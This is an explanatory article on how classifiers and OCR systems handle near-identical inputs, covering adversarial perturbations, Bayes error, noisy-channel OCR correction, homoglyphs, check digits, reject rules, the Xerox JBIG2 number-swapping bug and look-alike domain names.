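# How classifiers handle inputs that look almost the same

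## What makes two inputs nearly identical, and the two ways to get them wrong

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers that learn from data compute a number for every label, scaled so that the numbers add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities, and then return the label with the largest number. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write p(c | x) for the probability that a network assigns to label c when the input is x.

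The second step discards information. With two labels, a change to the input that moves a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer, but one that moves it from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. How far the probability moves depends on what the classifier learned from its training examples, and ordinary training doesn't tie that movement to what a person would notice. This matters most for near-identical pairs, which are two inputs that look the same, or almost the same, to a person under normal viewing. Some of these pairs should get the same label and others should get different labels, and learned classifiers make mistakes on both kinds.

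### Four kinds of near-identical pair

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, identifies each character by a code point, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines as an integer from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal. The Latin small "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic small "а" (U+0430) have different code points but look the same in most typefaces. Characters that look identical or nearly identical are called homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a technical standard on spoofing, gives the example of "paypal" and "pаypаl", where the second has Cyrillic letters in place of both a's. A person looking at the screen usually can't tell the two apart, but software that compares code points can.

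The capital letter O and the digit 0 also have separate code points, but here the classifier typically receives a picture, such as a scanned page, and has to work out the code point from the shape. In many typefaces the zero is slightly narrower, and in some the two shapes hardly differ. The digit 1, the lowercase l and the capital I cause the same problem. Many early typewriters had no keys for 0 and 1, so typists used O and l instead, and people who moved from typewriters to computers in the 1970s and 1980s sometimes kept the habit.

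Two photographs can differ in their pixels but have the same meaning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the usual illustration, in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a slightly altered copy that looks identical. Someone computed the alteration to produce the error (the section on pixel attacks explains how). An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong.

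A small change in pixels can also change an image's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A person who looks closely sees a 5, but the classifiers the paper considers still label it a 3.

### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

The panda is an example of a sensitivity error, in which the classifier changes its answer although the true label has not changed. The handwritten 3 is an example of an invariance error, in which the classifier keeps its answer although the true label has changed. To define these errors, Tramèr and colleagues assume an oracle, an ideal labeller that gives every input its true label or rejects it as unreadable. In their experiments, a panel of people serves as the oracle. Both errors involve an input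 x that the classifier labels correctly and a nearby input x′. For an invariance error, the oracle must give x′ a new label, so smudging a 3 into an unrecognisable blot doesn't count.

The true label depends on the task, so the same pair of inputs can call for opposite treatment. A filter for fraudulent mail should treat "pаypаl" with Cyrillic letters as an imitation of the company's name, since the victim will read it as the real one. If the filter recognises the Latin spelling but misses the Cyrillic one, it makes a sensitivity error. A domain name registry has to keep the two strings apart because different owners could hold them, and a system that merged them would make an invariance error.

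A classifier can easily eliminate one of the errors by accepting the other. A program that answers "3" to everything never changes its answer, so it never makes a sensitivity error. Real defences are far less crude, but they can also reduce sensitivity errors by making more of the other kind. Explaining why requires a measure of how close two images are.

### Measuring closeness

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers commonly rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting one image from another gives 3,072 differences, which researchers usually reduce to a single distance in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square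 root of the sum of the squared differences.

The choice of distance measure matters because two changes to an image can have nearly the same Euclidean length even though one changes a single value far more than the other does. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The largest single change is about 0.031, and the Euclidean length is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. If one black pixel turns white instead, three values change by 1. The Euclidean length is then √3, or about 1.73, but the largest single change is 1, about 32 times greater. By comparison, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the expected squared distance between two images of pure random noise is 512, which corresponds to a length of about 22.6.

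The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make to an input, measured by whichever distance the researcher picks. For CIFAR-10, the most common budget lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255. The budget is meant to approximate "looks the same", and people often fail to notice changes of that size.

The size of a change is a poor stand-in for whether a picture still shows the same thing. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) alters a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a largest single change of 240/255, thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a shift in colour saturation, but the fourth alteration turns it into a picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point with Euclidean length. In a photograph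 of a goldfinch, a change of length 19 is enough to replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

Other measures are designed to follow human vision more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is an older alternative to pixel distance. The more recent DreamSim compares two images' internal representations in neural networks that were further trained on a large set of human similarity judgements. These measures improve on pixel distance, but Muthukumar and colleagues point out that the ones built on neural networks are themselves open to adversarial attack. An attacker may therefore be able to fool both the measure and the classifier.

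A distance between images is aligned with meaning if, for any image, every image with the same label is closer to it than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label every new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. So neither the largest single change nor the Euclidean length measures meaning, and we should not expect a simple formula that does.

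### How suppressing one error can raise the other

The usual defence requires a network to give the same answer for every change within the budget. In the goldfinch example, with Euclidean length as the distance, a budget below 19 does not cover the imperceptible noise of length 19, so the network may still commit a sensitivity error there. If the budget is 19 or more, the network must answer "goldfinch" to the picture of a pineapple, which is an invariance error. No budget prevents both errors on this image. The right budget would also differ from image to image, since a small object takes less change to cover up than a large one.

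The argument is about one way of stating the goal, a fixed budget under a distance that ignores meaning. It doesn't prove that every classifier must trade one error for the other, since a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would make neither. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether networks trained this way make that trade in practice. They used handwritten digits, the one vision task for which strongly robust networks existed at the time. An automated procedure altered 100 digits by at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For 21 of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. On the images where people had switched, an ordinary network matched the new human label 33% of the time. A network that had undergone adversarial training (training on inputs attacked afresh as training goes on) against exactly this budget matched it 0% of the time.

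There are few of these images, and the ordinary network also did badly on them. A second test by the same researchers is more persuasive. They trained networks against budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks became steadily harder to fool with meaningless changes, but they agreed less with people about meaningful ones.

The usual scores do not show this. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. In principle, a test image counts towards robust accuracy only if no change within the budget makes the answer wrong. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still labelled correctly. The result is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Salvatore and colleagues report a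 standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

Robust accuracy treats the original image's label as correct for every altered version. If a goldfinch image is altered until it shows a pineapple, a network that still calls it a goldfinch is scored as correct. Muthukumar and colleagues describe robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness. The difference is probably slight for photographs when only small alterations are allowed, but it grows as the limit increases.

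### Bayes error, and why context matters

So far each input has had one true label, and the classifier was at fault for missing it. But if a typeface prints O and 0 identically, a picture of a lone character doesn't show which one it is, and even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong. This classifier's error rate, given the information it has, is the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, describe it as a limit that the data distribution places on every model. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) likewise attributes it to overlap between the classes, not to any flaw in a classifier's design.

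*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the Bayes error for any number of classes as the average, over all inputs x, of 1 − max p(c | x), where the maximum is over the classes c. The term p(c | x) is the true probability of class c given the input, which a network can only estimate. The best strategy is to pick the most likely class for each input, which leaves a 1 − max p(c | x) chance of being wrong.

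Suppose a scanner reads serial codes in a typeface that draws O and 0 exactly alike, and 60% of the round shapes in these codes are zeros. The scanner does best by always answering "zero", which is wrong 40% of the time, so the Bayes error is 40%. Another million labelled shapes would make the 60% estimate more precise, but neither the extra data nor a larger network would change the best answer or reduce its error.

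A classifier that also sees the neighbouring characters can make fewer errors on the same shapes. Suppose half of the round shapes appear among digits, where 95% are zeros, and half among letters, where 25% are zeros, so the average is still 60%. The best policy is now to answer "zero" among digits, with 5% errors, and "O" among letters, with 25% errors. This lowers the overall Bayes error to 15%. Context is information outside the ambiguous item that bears on its label. The next section, on printed characters, gives the general rule for weighing context against the evidence of the shape.

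Losing information has the reverse effect. In effect, people classified the original CIFAR-10 photographs before they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, between 47 and 63 people labelled each shrunken test image, and Ushio and colleagues note that this harder task made the labels less certain. Human uncertainty is only a rough guide to the Bayes error, though. An estimate based on those labels was higher than one network's error rate, which would be impossible if the estimate were right. Apparently the small images contain information that the labellers did not use.

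A person can name the animal in the altered panda image from the pixels alone, so the Bayes error is close to zero. Context may help a network there, but a lack of context doesn't cause its mistake. Whether homoglyphs are ambiguous depends on the form of the input. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" can be impossible to tell apart as pictures, but they have different code points. The code points don't show whether someone intends to deceive, though context can help with that too. For example, the English word "circle" has a look-alike in Cyrillic letters. The Unicode Consortium considers the look-alike appropriate in a domain name with the Cyrillic ending .рф, but suggests that a browser may want to warn the user when it appears in front of .com.

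Error rates also need to be interpreted differently when the ambiguity is deliberate. Accidental ambiguity, such as a worn zero on a printed form, occurs at some rate in ordinary material, so an average over that material describes it well. The average is a poor guide to attacks because an attacker chooses the input. The CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy misclassifies about one ordinary photograph in twenty, yet every test photograph it classifies correctly has an altered copy that it gets wrong. Context doesn't automatically protect against this, because an attacker may control the context too. In the serial code example, anyone who knows the scanner's policy can put a zero among letters, and the scanner will read it as an O every time.

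## Printed letters and digits that only their neighbours can settle

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of a page into searchable text. It mixes up 0 with O and 1 with l or I, and it confuses 5 with S when a scan is too coarse to show the corner at the top of the 5. Human readers rarely notice the problem, since a round shape in the middle of a word is obviously a letter. In the serial code example above, looking at the neighbouring characters cut the error rate from 40% to 15%. OCR software can also use neighbouring characters in ordinary text, but it needs a rule for how much weight to give them relative to the character's own shape.

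### The noisy-channel rule

The software should pick the text that is most probable given the image. Bayes' theorem splits that probability into parts that are easier to estimate:

P(text | image) = P(image | text) × P(text) / P(image)

P(image) is the same for every candidate text, so the best choice is the text with the largest P(image | text) × P(text). This is the noisy-channel rule, named after Claude Shannon's model of a message damaged by a noisy line. *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues, 2023) calls the first factor the noise model and the second the language model, or prior. The noise model gives the probability that a certain text would look like this on the page. The language model gives the probability of the text before anyone looks at the page.

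Suppose 60% of the zeros in some typeface come out of the scanner as a certain kind of oval, and so do 50% of the capital O's. These likelihoods, 0.6 and 0.5, don't have to add up to 1 because they are shares of different characters. If zeros and O's are equally common, an oval of this kind is a zero with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. The best guess is "zero", and it is wrong about 45% of the time.

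Now put the oval in "B?OK", and suppose that O has a prior probability of 0.999 in that position. The probability of O becomes

(0.5 × 0.999) / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.6 × 0.001) = 0.4995 / 0.5001 ≈ 0.999

The shape still favours zero slightly, but the answer is now "O" and the chance of error is about 0.1%. Any prior above 0.55 for O would have changed the answer. To overturn a prior of 0.999, the image would have to be more than 999 times as probable for a zero as for an O. A clear slash through the zero might be enough, but a slightly narrower oval won't be. The software will therefore misread a page that does say "B0OK". A later section covers models in which the prior outweighs the printed shape in this way.

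### Word lists

The simplest source for P(text) is a list of words with their frequencies, which a correction program applies after the OCR engine has finished. At that stage the program has the engine's output instead of the image, so its noise model is a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the engine mistakes one character for another. Hemmer and colleagues estimated one from 243,107 characters of English competition data. In their matrix, a misread "1" usually turns into a similar shape such as "i", "t" or "l", and seldom into "8" or "Q". They calculate the probability of a whole misread word by multiplying the probabilities for its characters.

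The string "B0OK" isn't on the list, but "BOOK" is, and they differ by one common confusion, so the program changes "B0OK" to "BOOK". However, the engine's text output doesn't show whether O was almost as likely as 0 or very unlikely. Some engines also give a confidence score for what they read, and *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (2024) combines those scores with a language model to recover some of this information.

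A word list can't catch a misreading that is itself a word. If the r and n in "modern" run together, the engine may read "modem", which passes any spelling check. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* puts such errors at about 59% of all OCR errors. A shorter list would catch more of them, but it would also flag more correct words. Hemmer and colleagues cite an example from research on typing errors, in which removing "coping" from the list would catch 4 misspellings of "copying" but flag 22 correct uses of "coping".

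### Character n-grams and Viterbi decoding

A word list is also little help with names and rare words. A character n-gram model avoids this problem by learning how often short runs of characters occur. It can rate "OOK" as more likely than "0OK" even in a surname absent from its training data. *OCR Error Correction Using Character Correction and Feature-Based Word Classification* (2016) uses such runs alongside a word list, a confusion matrix and the frequencies of word sequences.

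If two neighbouring characters are both unclear, each is part of the other's context, so the program has to choose them together. *The Viterbi algorithm as an aid in text recognition* (Neuhoff, 1975) treats English as a Markov source, in which the probability of each character depends only on the one or few before it. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable string without trying every possible one.

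Suppose a page has two unclear shapes followed by a clear percent sign. The first shape is 5 or S, with likelihood 0.5 for each. The second is 0 or O, with likelihoods 0.6 and 0.5 as before. A word starts with S with probability 0.05 and with 5 with probability 0.01. The probability that O follows S is 0.1, and so is the probability that 0 follows 5. The probability that 0 follows S, or that O follows 5, is 0.001 in each case. A percent sign follows 0 with probability 0.05 and O with probability 0.0001.

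| Reading | Score after two characters | Score after the percent sign |
|---|---|---|
| SO | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00125 | 0.000000125 |
| 50 | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0003 | 0.000015 |
| S0 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.000015 | none |
| 5O | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0000025 | none |

After two characters, the algorithm keeps the best reading for each possible last character, which leaves "50" and "SO". It can discard "S0" because "50" ends in the same character with a higher score, and whatever follows will affect both equally. "SO" is ahead at this point, but the percent sign puts "50%" ahead by a factor of 120. A program that settled each character as it went would have written "SO%".

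The Viterbi algorithm greatly reduces the computation needed for longer strings. The tutorial *The Text Recognition Problem* uses the word "CAT" and a four-letter alphabet as its example, which gives only 64 possible strings. Ten characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits give about 3.7 quadrillion, but the algorithm compares only 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of neighbours at each step. *Experiments in Text Recognition with the Modified Viterbi Algorithm* (Shinghal and Toussaint, 1979) limited the search further with a heuristic and tested it on machine-printed text. The most probable string may still not be a word, so *An Integrated Algorithm for Text Recognition* (Hull, Srihari and Choudhari, 1983) combined character confusions and letter sequences with a word list.

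The same approach works with whole words instead of characters, so that "modern" is chosen over "modem" before "history". Here a wrong choice early in the line can distort later ones. Hemmer and colleagues describe the usual precaution, beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidate readings instead of one.

### Neural correctors

A neural corrector learns P(text | OCR output) directly from pairs of damaged and correct text, without splitting it into two factors. It can use characters on both sides of an error, but these help only if the OCR engine has read most of them correctly. Gupte, Romanov and colleagues (2021), in *Lights, Camera, Action! A Framework to Improve NLP Accuracy over OCR documents*, trained a corrector to choose an action for each character, such as keeping, replacing or deleting it. It turned "! will protect this cky and save it" into "I will protect this city and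 save it". On pages from one collection, it raised the share of correct words from 92.7% to 96.2% when the pages were lightly degraded and from 66.1% to 73.2% when they were heavily degraded, which still left more than a quarter of the words wrong.

Large language models can use a whole paragraph or article as context. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, gave four teams damaged transcripts of English, French and German newspapers and books from the 17th to the 20th century. The teams' systems never saw the page images. The organisers scored the systems with a variant of the character error rate (CER). The CER is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the true text. The variant also counts the inserted characters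 in the denominator, so it can't exceed 1.

The best system, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, lowered the error from 0.0226 to 0.0050. They had trained their model further on historical documents and examples of OCR errors. The gain was much larger on noisier text. On the noisiest German pages, the best result cut the error from 0.0546 to 0.0082, but on nearly clean ones only from 0.0040 to 0.0029. Another team prompted a smaller general model without further training, and it raised the error on French text from 0.0176 to 0.0185. It improved more passages than it damaged, but the damage outweighed the improvements.

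The noisy-channel rule suggests why training on old documents matters. A model trained mostly on modern text assigns too little probability to old spellings and foreign phrases, so it wrongly changes them. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), adding a language model worsened every pipeline's overall edit-distance results. One model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

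### Looking harder at the shape

An older remedy works on the other factor, P(image | text). In *Disambiguation of characters by a second-stage classifier*, Zhou and Pavlidis (1993) grouped characters that differ only in fine detail. When their first classifier assigned a shape to one of these groups, a second stage examined it again. One method compared the geometry of the strokes and arcs in the first classifier's two best guesses. The other went back to the original grey-scale scan, because converting a scan to black and white can erase a small corner or gap. Zhou and Pavlidis report a substantial improvement on address blocks from the US Postal Service.

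A closer look at a character helps by making the two likelihoods differ more. Suppose a careful width measurement gives a result that occurs for 90% of zeros and 10% of O's. With equal priors, the error on such a shape drops from 45% to 10%, without using the neighbours. If the typeface draws both characters identically, a closer look can't separate them, and the program has to rely on context. Context works when one reading is much more probable than the other in that position, as in "B?OK", but it helps little with a serial number in which any character can follow any other.

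In *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy*, Belzarena, Mowlavi and colleagues (2025) revived the study of shapes and combined it with context. A typewriter prints each character nearly the same way every time, so their program sorts all of a document's character images into clusters. If more than 60% of a cluster has the same label, the program gives that label to the rest. They tested this on typewritten archives from Uruguay's dictatorship and on European newspapers.

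With CharNet, a weak OCR engine for this material, the method lowered the character error rate on the archives by 1.16 percentage points from 33.2%. With Google's commercial engine, it raised the rate by 0.53 points from 6.1%, and only about a third of its changes were right. For most characters, Google's engine was already using better evidence than the clusters could supply. Some mistakes arose because the program rescaled and centred the images, so it couldn't distinguish a capital C, S, V or X from its lowercase form. The researchers suggest using the method to flag doubtful characters for a person or a language model to check.

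The opposite extreme is to ignore what characters look like. Huang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, in *Cryptogram Decoding for OCR using Numerization Strings*, grouped matching shapes and then treated the page as a cipher. A word with the pattern 1-2-3-3-2-3-3-2-4-4-2, where each number stands for one shape, must be "Mississippi", since no other English word fits. The program read 88% of the characters correctly in clean news stories set in unusual typefaces, and 74% in scanned government reports, where it missed every digit, capital letter and punctuation mark. Word patterns can identify an unfamiliar "e", but a program also needs the shape to choose between 0 and O.

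### Matching damaged names by how characters look

Some tasks don't require corrected text. Economists who study old company records, for example, try to match entries in two books that refer to the same firm, a task called record linkage, and OCR errors may have damaged both entries. They often compare names by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. This distance treats all substitutions alike, so "B0OK" is as close to "BLOK" as to "BOOK", although an OCR engine is far more likely to produce "B0OK" from "BOOK".

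In *Quantifying Character Similarity with Vision Transformers*, Yang, Arora and colleagues (2023) based the penalty for substituting one character for another on how similar the two look. A person could set these penalties by hand for the Latin alphabet, but the script shared by Chinese, Japanese and Korean has over 38,000 characters, which make more than 700 million pairs. The researchers instead trained a neural network on characters rendered in 13 to 62 fonts per script. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training pulls the lists for the same character together and pushes those for different characters apart. Look-alikes still end up close together because they share most of their visual features. The distance between two characters' lists is the penalty for swapping them, while the penalty for an insertion or deletion is still 1.

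For the main test, the researchers took 1,092 customers and suppliers from a 1950s Japanese business publication and linked them by hand to an index of about 7,000 firms. They read the names with two OCR engines, one with a language model and one without. The new distance linked between 73% and 84% of the names correctly, depending on the combination of engines, and beat Levenshtein distance by about 4 percentage points on average. In a harder test with 238 firms and a directory roughly ten times larger, it scored 82.4%, compared with 75.2% for the next-best string-matching method and 73.1% for Levenshtein distance.

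The researchers also made artificial test sets from place and company names that two engines had read differently. The new distance got 29% right for Korean and between 46% and 48% for Japanese and the two forms of Chinese. It beat every other method, but for Simplified Chinese it was only 0.3 points ahead of a program with a hand-made dictionary of strokes.

In the noisy-channel rule, visual similarity takes the place of the noise model, and the firm directory serves as the word list. The method doesn't need examples of OCR errors, which are scarce for most scripts. Its weakness is that real names can also differ by one look-alike character. The Japanese surnames 太田 and 大田 differ by a single dot, and a low penalty for that substitution makes it easier to merge two families or firms, an invariance error. The researchers found that in most of the method's mistakes, it chose a wrong entry that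 looked like the right one. More information can fix some of these mistakes. On the 238 firms, an earlier system that compared the original images as well as the text reached 94.5%.

### Two alphabets on one page

Uzbek is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and official documents often mix them in one sentence. The two alphabets share shapes such as a, e, o, p, c and x, so an OCR engine may read the Cyrillic word "ер" (earth) as the Latin letters "ep". Looking more closely at the printed letters can't show which alphabet they belong to, and a search for the Cyrillic word won't find the misread one.

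Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, built a corrector for confidential engineering and telecommunications reports. They collected 5,204 lines of real OCR output with correct transcriptions, found 359 homoglyph errors and sorted them by hand:

| Type of homoglyph error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 184 | 51.3% |
| Several adjacent characters | 66 | 18.4% |
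| Several separate positions in one word | 77 | 21.4% |
| The whole word in the wrong alphabet | 32 | 8.9% |

They used these shares to generate realistic errors in clean text, which produced about 2.3 million training pairs. They drew the individual substitutions from Unicode's tables of confusable characters and weighted each by how often it occurred in the scans. The corrector is a version of ByT5, a language model that reads text as bytes. Most language models read chunks of several letters, so one wrong character can change how a word splits into chunks. In bytes, replacing a Cyrillic letter with a Latin one is a small, regular change.

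The corrector lowered the character error rate by 36.2%, from 0.0578 to 0.0369. It restored 91.3% of the homoglyphs and introduced 84 new errors. A general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, restored 52.4% and introduced 1,132 new errors. A corrector with fixed rules restored 99.3% of the homoglyphs in artificial test data but only 7.2% in the real lines.

The size of the gain depended on the alphabet and the scan. The two mixed groups have fewer than 400 lines each, and the other groups have at least 1,000.

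| Alphabet | CER on clean scans | CER on noisy scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | from 0.0608 to 0.0403 (down 33.7%) | from 0.0569 to 0.0365 (down 35.9%) |
| Latin | from 0.0610 to 0.0438 (down 28.2%) | from 0.0550 to 0.0374 (down 32.0%) |
| Mixed | from 0.0572 to 0.0311 (down 45.6%) | from 0.0348 to 0.0206 (down 40.8%) |

The gains were largest on mixed pages, where homoglyph errors were almost five times as frequent as elsewhere. But homoglyphs can't explain most of the overall improvement, because there was only about one such error for every 14 or 15 lines, and pages in a single alphabet also improved by around a third. The corrector must also have repaired many ordinary errors, such as lost accents and wrongly split words.

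The same network made the real lines 7.1% worse when its training text contained random errors, but 15.1% better when it contained homoglyph errors. The improvement rose to 36.2% after the researchers added the measured error shares, text in the style of the reports and a limit on edits, but they did not measure the effects of these changes separately. They calculated the error shares from 359 errors in the test lines, so the final result may be somewhat optimistic. All the documents came from one organisation, whose mix of errors may not be typical.

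The limit on edits protects text that the surrounding language can't help correct. The reports contain strings such as "KMK 2.01.03-19" and "LMS.TUIT.UZ", which Qwen2.5-7B tended to treat as misspelled words and rewrite. If the corrector's output differs from the original line by more than three characters, the system discards the output and keeps the original. This preserves technical strings when the model tries to rewrite them extensively, but it also leaves lines with four or more real errors unrepaired. The limit counts changes, not where they fall, so it would not stop the corrector from replacing a single 0 with an O inside a code.

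## Codes, scanned figures and domain names with little or no context

Technical codes like those in the Uzbek reports give a corrector little context, and in many serial numbers any letter or digit can fill any position. A program trying to tell O from 0 must then rely on shape alone. For the oval in the previous section, its best guess has about a 54.5% chance of being right. If a code contains three such ovals and they are independent, the chance of reading all three correctly is 0.545³, or about 16%. A wrong reading may also be a valid code for something else, so it produces no error message.

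### Codes designed for reading

The issuer of a code can make up for missing context in advance by leaving confusable characters out of the alphabet. A vehicle identification number has 17 characters and never uses I, O or Q, so a program that knows the format can read any character that looks like O or 0 as a zero. In the noisy-channel rule, this amounts to a prior of 0 for the letter O. Excluding the three letters reduces the number of possible ten-character codes from about 3.7 quadrillion to 1.5 quadrillion, but adding an eleventh character more than makes up the difference. Some ambiguity remains, because vehicle numbers can still contain S and 5, B and 8, and Z and 2.

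An issuer who controls the printing can also use a typeface that makes similar characters easier to tell apart, for instance by putting a slash through the zero. However, a low-resolution scan can blur the slash, and the typeface is lost when someone copies the code by hand.

A third method is to add check characters, which the issuer computes from the rest of the code. International bank account numbers use two check digits, chosen so that the whole number, after some rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Suppose a simple code starts with 61626. The check digits are 05, because 6162605 is 97 × 63,532 + 1. Now suppose a bad scan makes each of the three 6s look as much like an 8 as a 6. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible readings, and seven of them are wrong:

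| Reading | Remainder after division by 97 |
|---|---|
| 6162605 | 1 |
| 6162805 | 7 |
| 6182605 | 19 |
| 6182805 | 25 |
| 8162605 | 55 |
| 8162805 | 61 |
| 8182605 | 73 |
| 8182805 | 79 |

Only the true reading leaves a remainder of 1, so the program can identify all three digits without any context. If wrong readings pass at random, each with a 1 in 97 chance, seven of them produce about 0.07 false passes on average, and the true reading is the only one left about 93% of the time. A single check character based on division by 11, which North American vehicle numbers use, helps much less, because seven wrong readings would produce about 0.64 false passes on average.

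Whether a wrong reading passes can depend on the type of error. The division by 97 catches every error in a single digit, because changing one digit never changes the number by a multiple of 97. But it can miss a letter misread as a digit. The check on bank account numbers converts each letter to two digits before dividing, so O becomes 24. Reading that O as a 0 shifts all the digits in front of it, and about one such error in 97 should pass.

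The check becomes less useful as the number of ambiguous characters grows. Ten characters with two possible readings each give 1,023 wrong readings of the code, and about ten of those would pass. The program also has to keep the alternatives for each character. If an OCR engine outputs only its best guess, the check can reveal that the code is wrong but can't correct it. Check characters don't prevent forgery, since anyone who knows the formula can compute the right ones for a made-up code.

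### Refusing to answer

A program can also decline to answer and pass the item to a person. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, gives the best policy when an error costs 1 and a refusal costs d:

answer with the most probable label if max p(c | x) ≥ 1 − d, and otherwise refuse

Here p(c | x) is again the probability of label c given the input x. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − max p(c | x), the chance of being wrong, while refusing always has a loss of d. Under the rule, the classifier takes the option with the lower expected loss.

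Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and asking a person counts as a loss of 0.1, so that d is 0.1 and the program needs a probability of at least 0.9 to answer. It passes the oval to a person because the best label has a probability of only 0.545. In the serial code example from the first section, it answers "zero" among digits, where 95% of the round shapes are zeros, and asks a person among letters, where the best answer is right only 75% of the time. Errors fall from 15% to 2.5% of all round shapes, but a person has to look at half of the shapes. The average loss falls from 0.15 to 0.075. With only two labels, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so the program should always answer if d is above 0.5.

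Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. An overconfident classifier will answer when it should refuse, and a system that doesn't estimate its uncertainty can't use the rule.

### The Xerox scanners that changed numbers

In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and found wrong numbers in the copy. Kriesel recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that each room on the plan had a box giving its floor area, and that the copy showed about 22 square metres for one room but only 14 for a much larger room next to it. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13. The errors were the same on every run with one Xerox model but varied between runs with another.

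The errors came from how the machines compressed the image, not from text recognition, which Kriesel had switched off. The machines saved scans in JBIG2, an image format for scanned text. To save space, the compression program can cut the page into small patches, most of them single characters, group the patches that look alike, and store only one from each group. It then pastes that patch wherever a member of the group occurred. If the program puts a small 6 into a group of 8s, the copy shows an 8 where the 6 was.

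JBIG2 also allows a file to store the differences between each original patch and its stand-in, so the original can be restored exactly. Kriesel concluded that Xerox's software had left out this step.

The matcher tested whether two patches were similar enough to share one image. It was not a learned classifier, since it had not learned from labelled examples and did not assign labels such as "6" or "8". Its mistake was still in effect an invariance error, because it treated two shapes with different meanings as the same. The clustering method of Belzarena and colleagues in the previous section also groups a document's character images, but it changes only the transcription, whereas the Xerox machines changed the scan itself.

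Readers had little chance of noticing the wrong digits, which were sharp and in the right typeface because they were copied from elsewhere on the same page. Ordinary compression usually leaves a damaged character blurred or blocky, so readers know not to trust it. In a test page of small numbers, many 6s turned into 8s, and each false 8 had the dent on its left side that distinguishes an 8 from a 6. Kriesel's two accidental discoveries both depended on context that a lone measurement or dose would lack. In one, the room areas didn't fit the drawing. In the other, a 65 in a table of costs had become an 85, which broke the ascending order of the column.

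Xerox at first defended its default settings. A correction to HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* repeated the company's claim that the error appeared only if users changed both the compression and the image quality. On 9 August Kriesel reproduced it with the recommended compression and a higher resolution than Xerox advised. Three days later Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old bug could alter numbers in every compression mode. The company released patches for hundreds of thousands of machines, and the version Kriesel tested removed the pattern matching entirely.

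The patches could not repair old files. If a file contains only the substitute character, nobody can tell from it what the original was, even with a better OCR engine. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archives. A check character could have revealed an altered part number, but floor areas and prices don't have one.

### Domain names that look alike

A domain name with a Cyrillic "а" leads to a different site from the same name with a Latin "a", but the two can look identical in the address bar.

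An internationalised domain name (IDN) contains characters beyond the basic Latin letters, digits and hyphen. The domain name system handles only those basic characters, so software converts other names into a code called Punycode, which starts with "xn--". For example, öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at. Showing the Punycode form in a browser exposes look-alike names, but it also makes legitimate Russian, Arabic and Hindi names unreadable.

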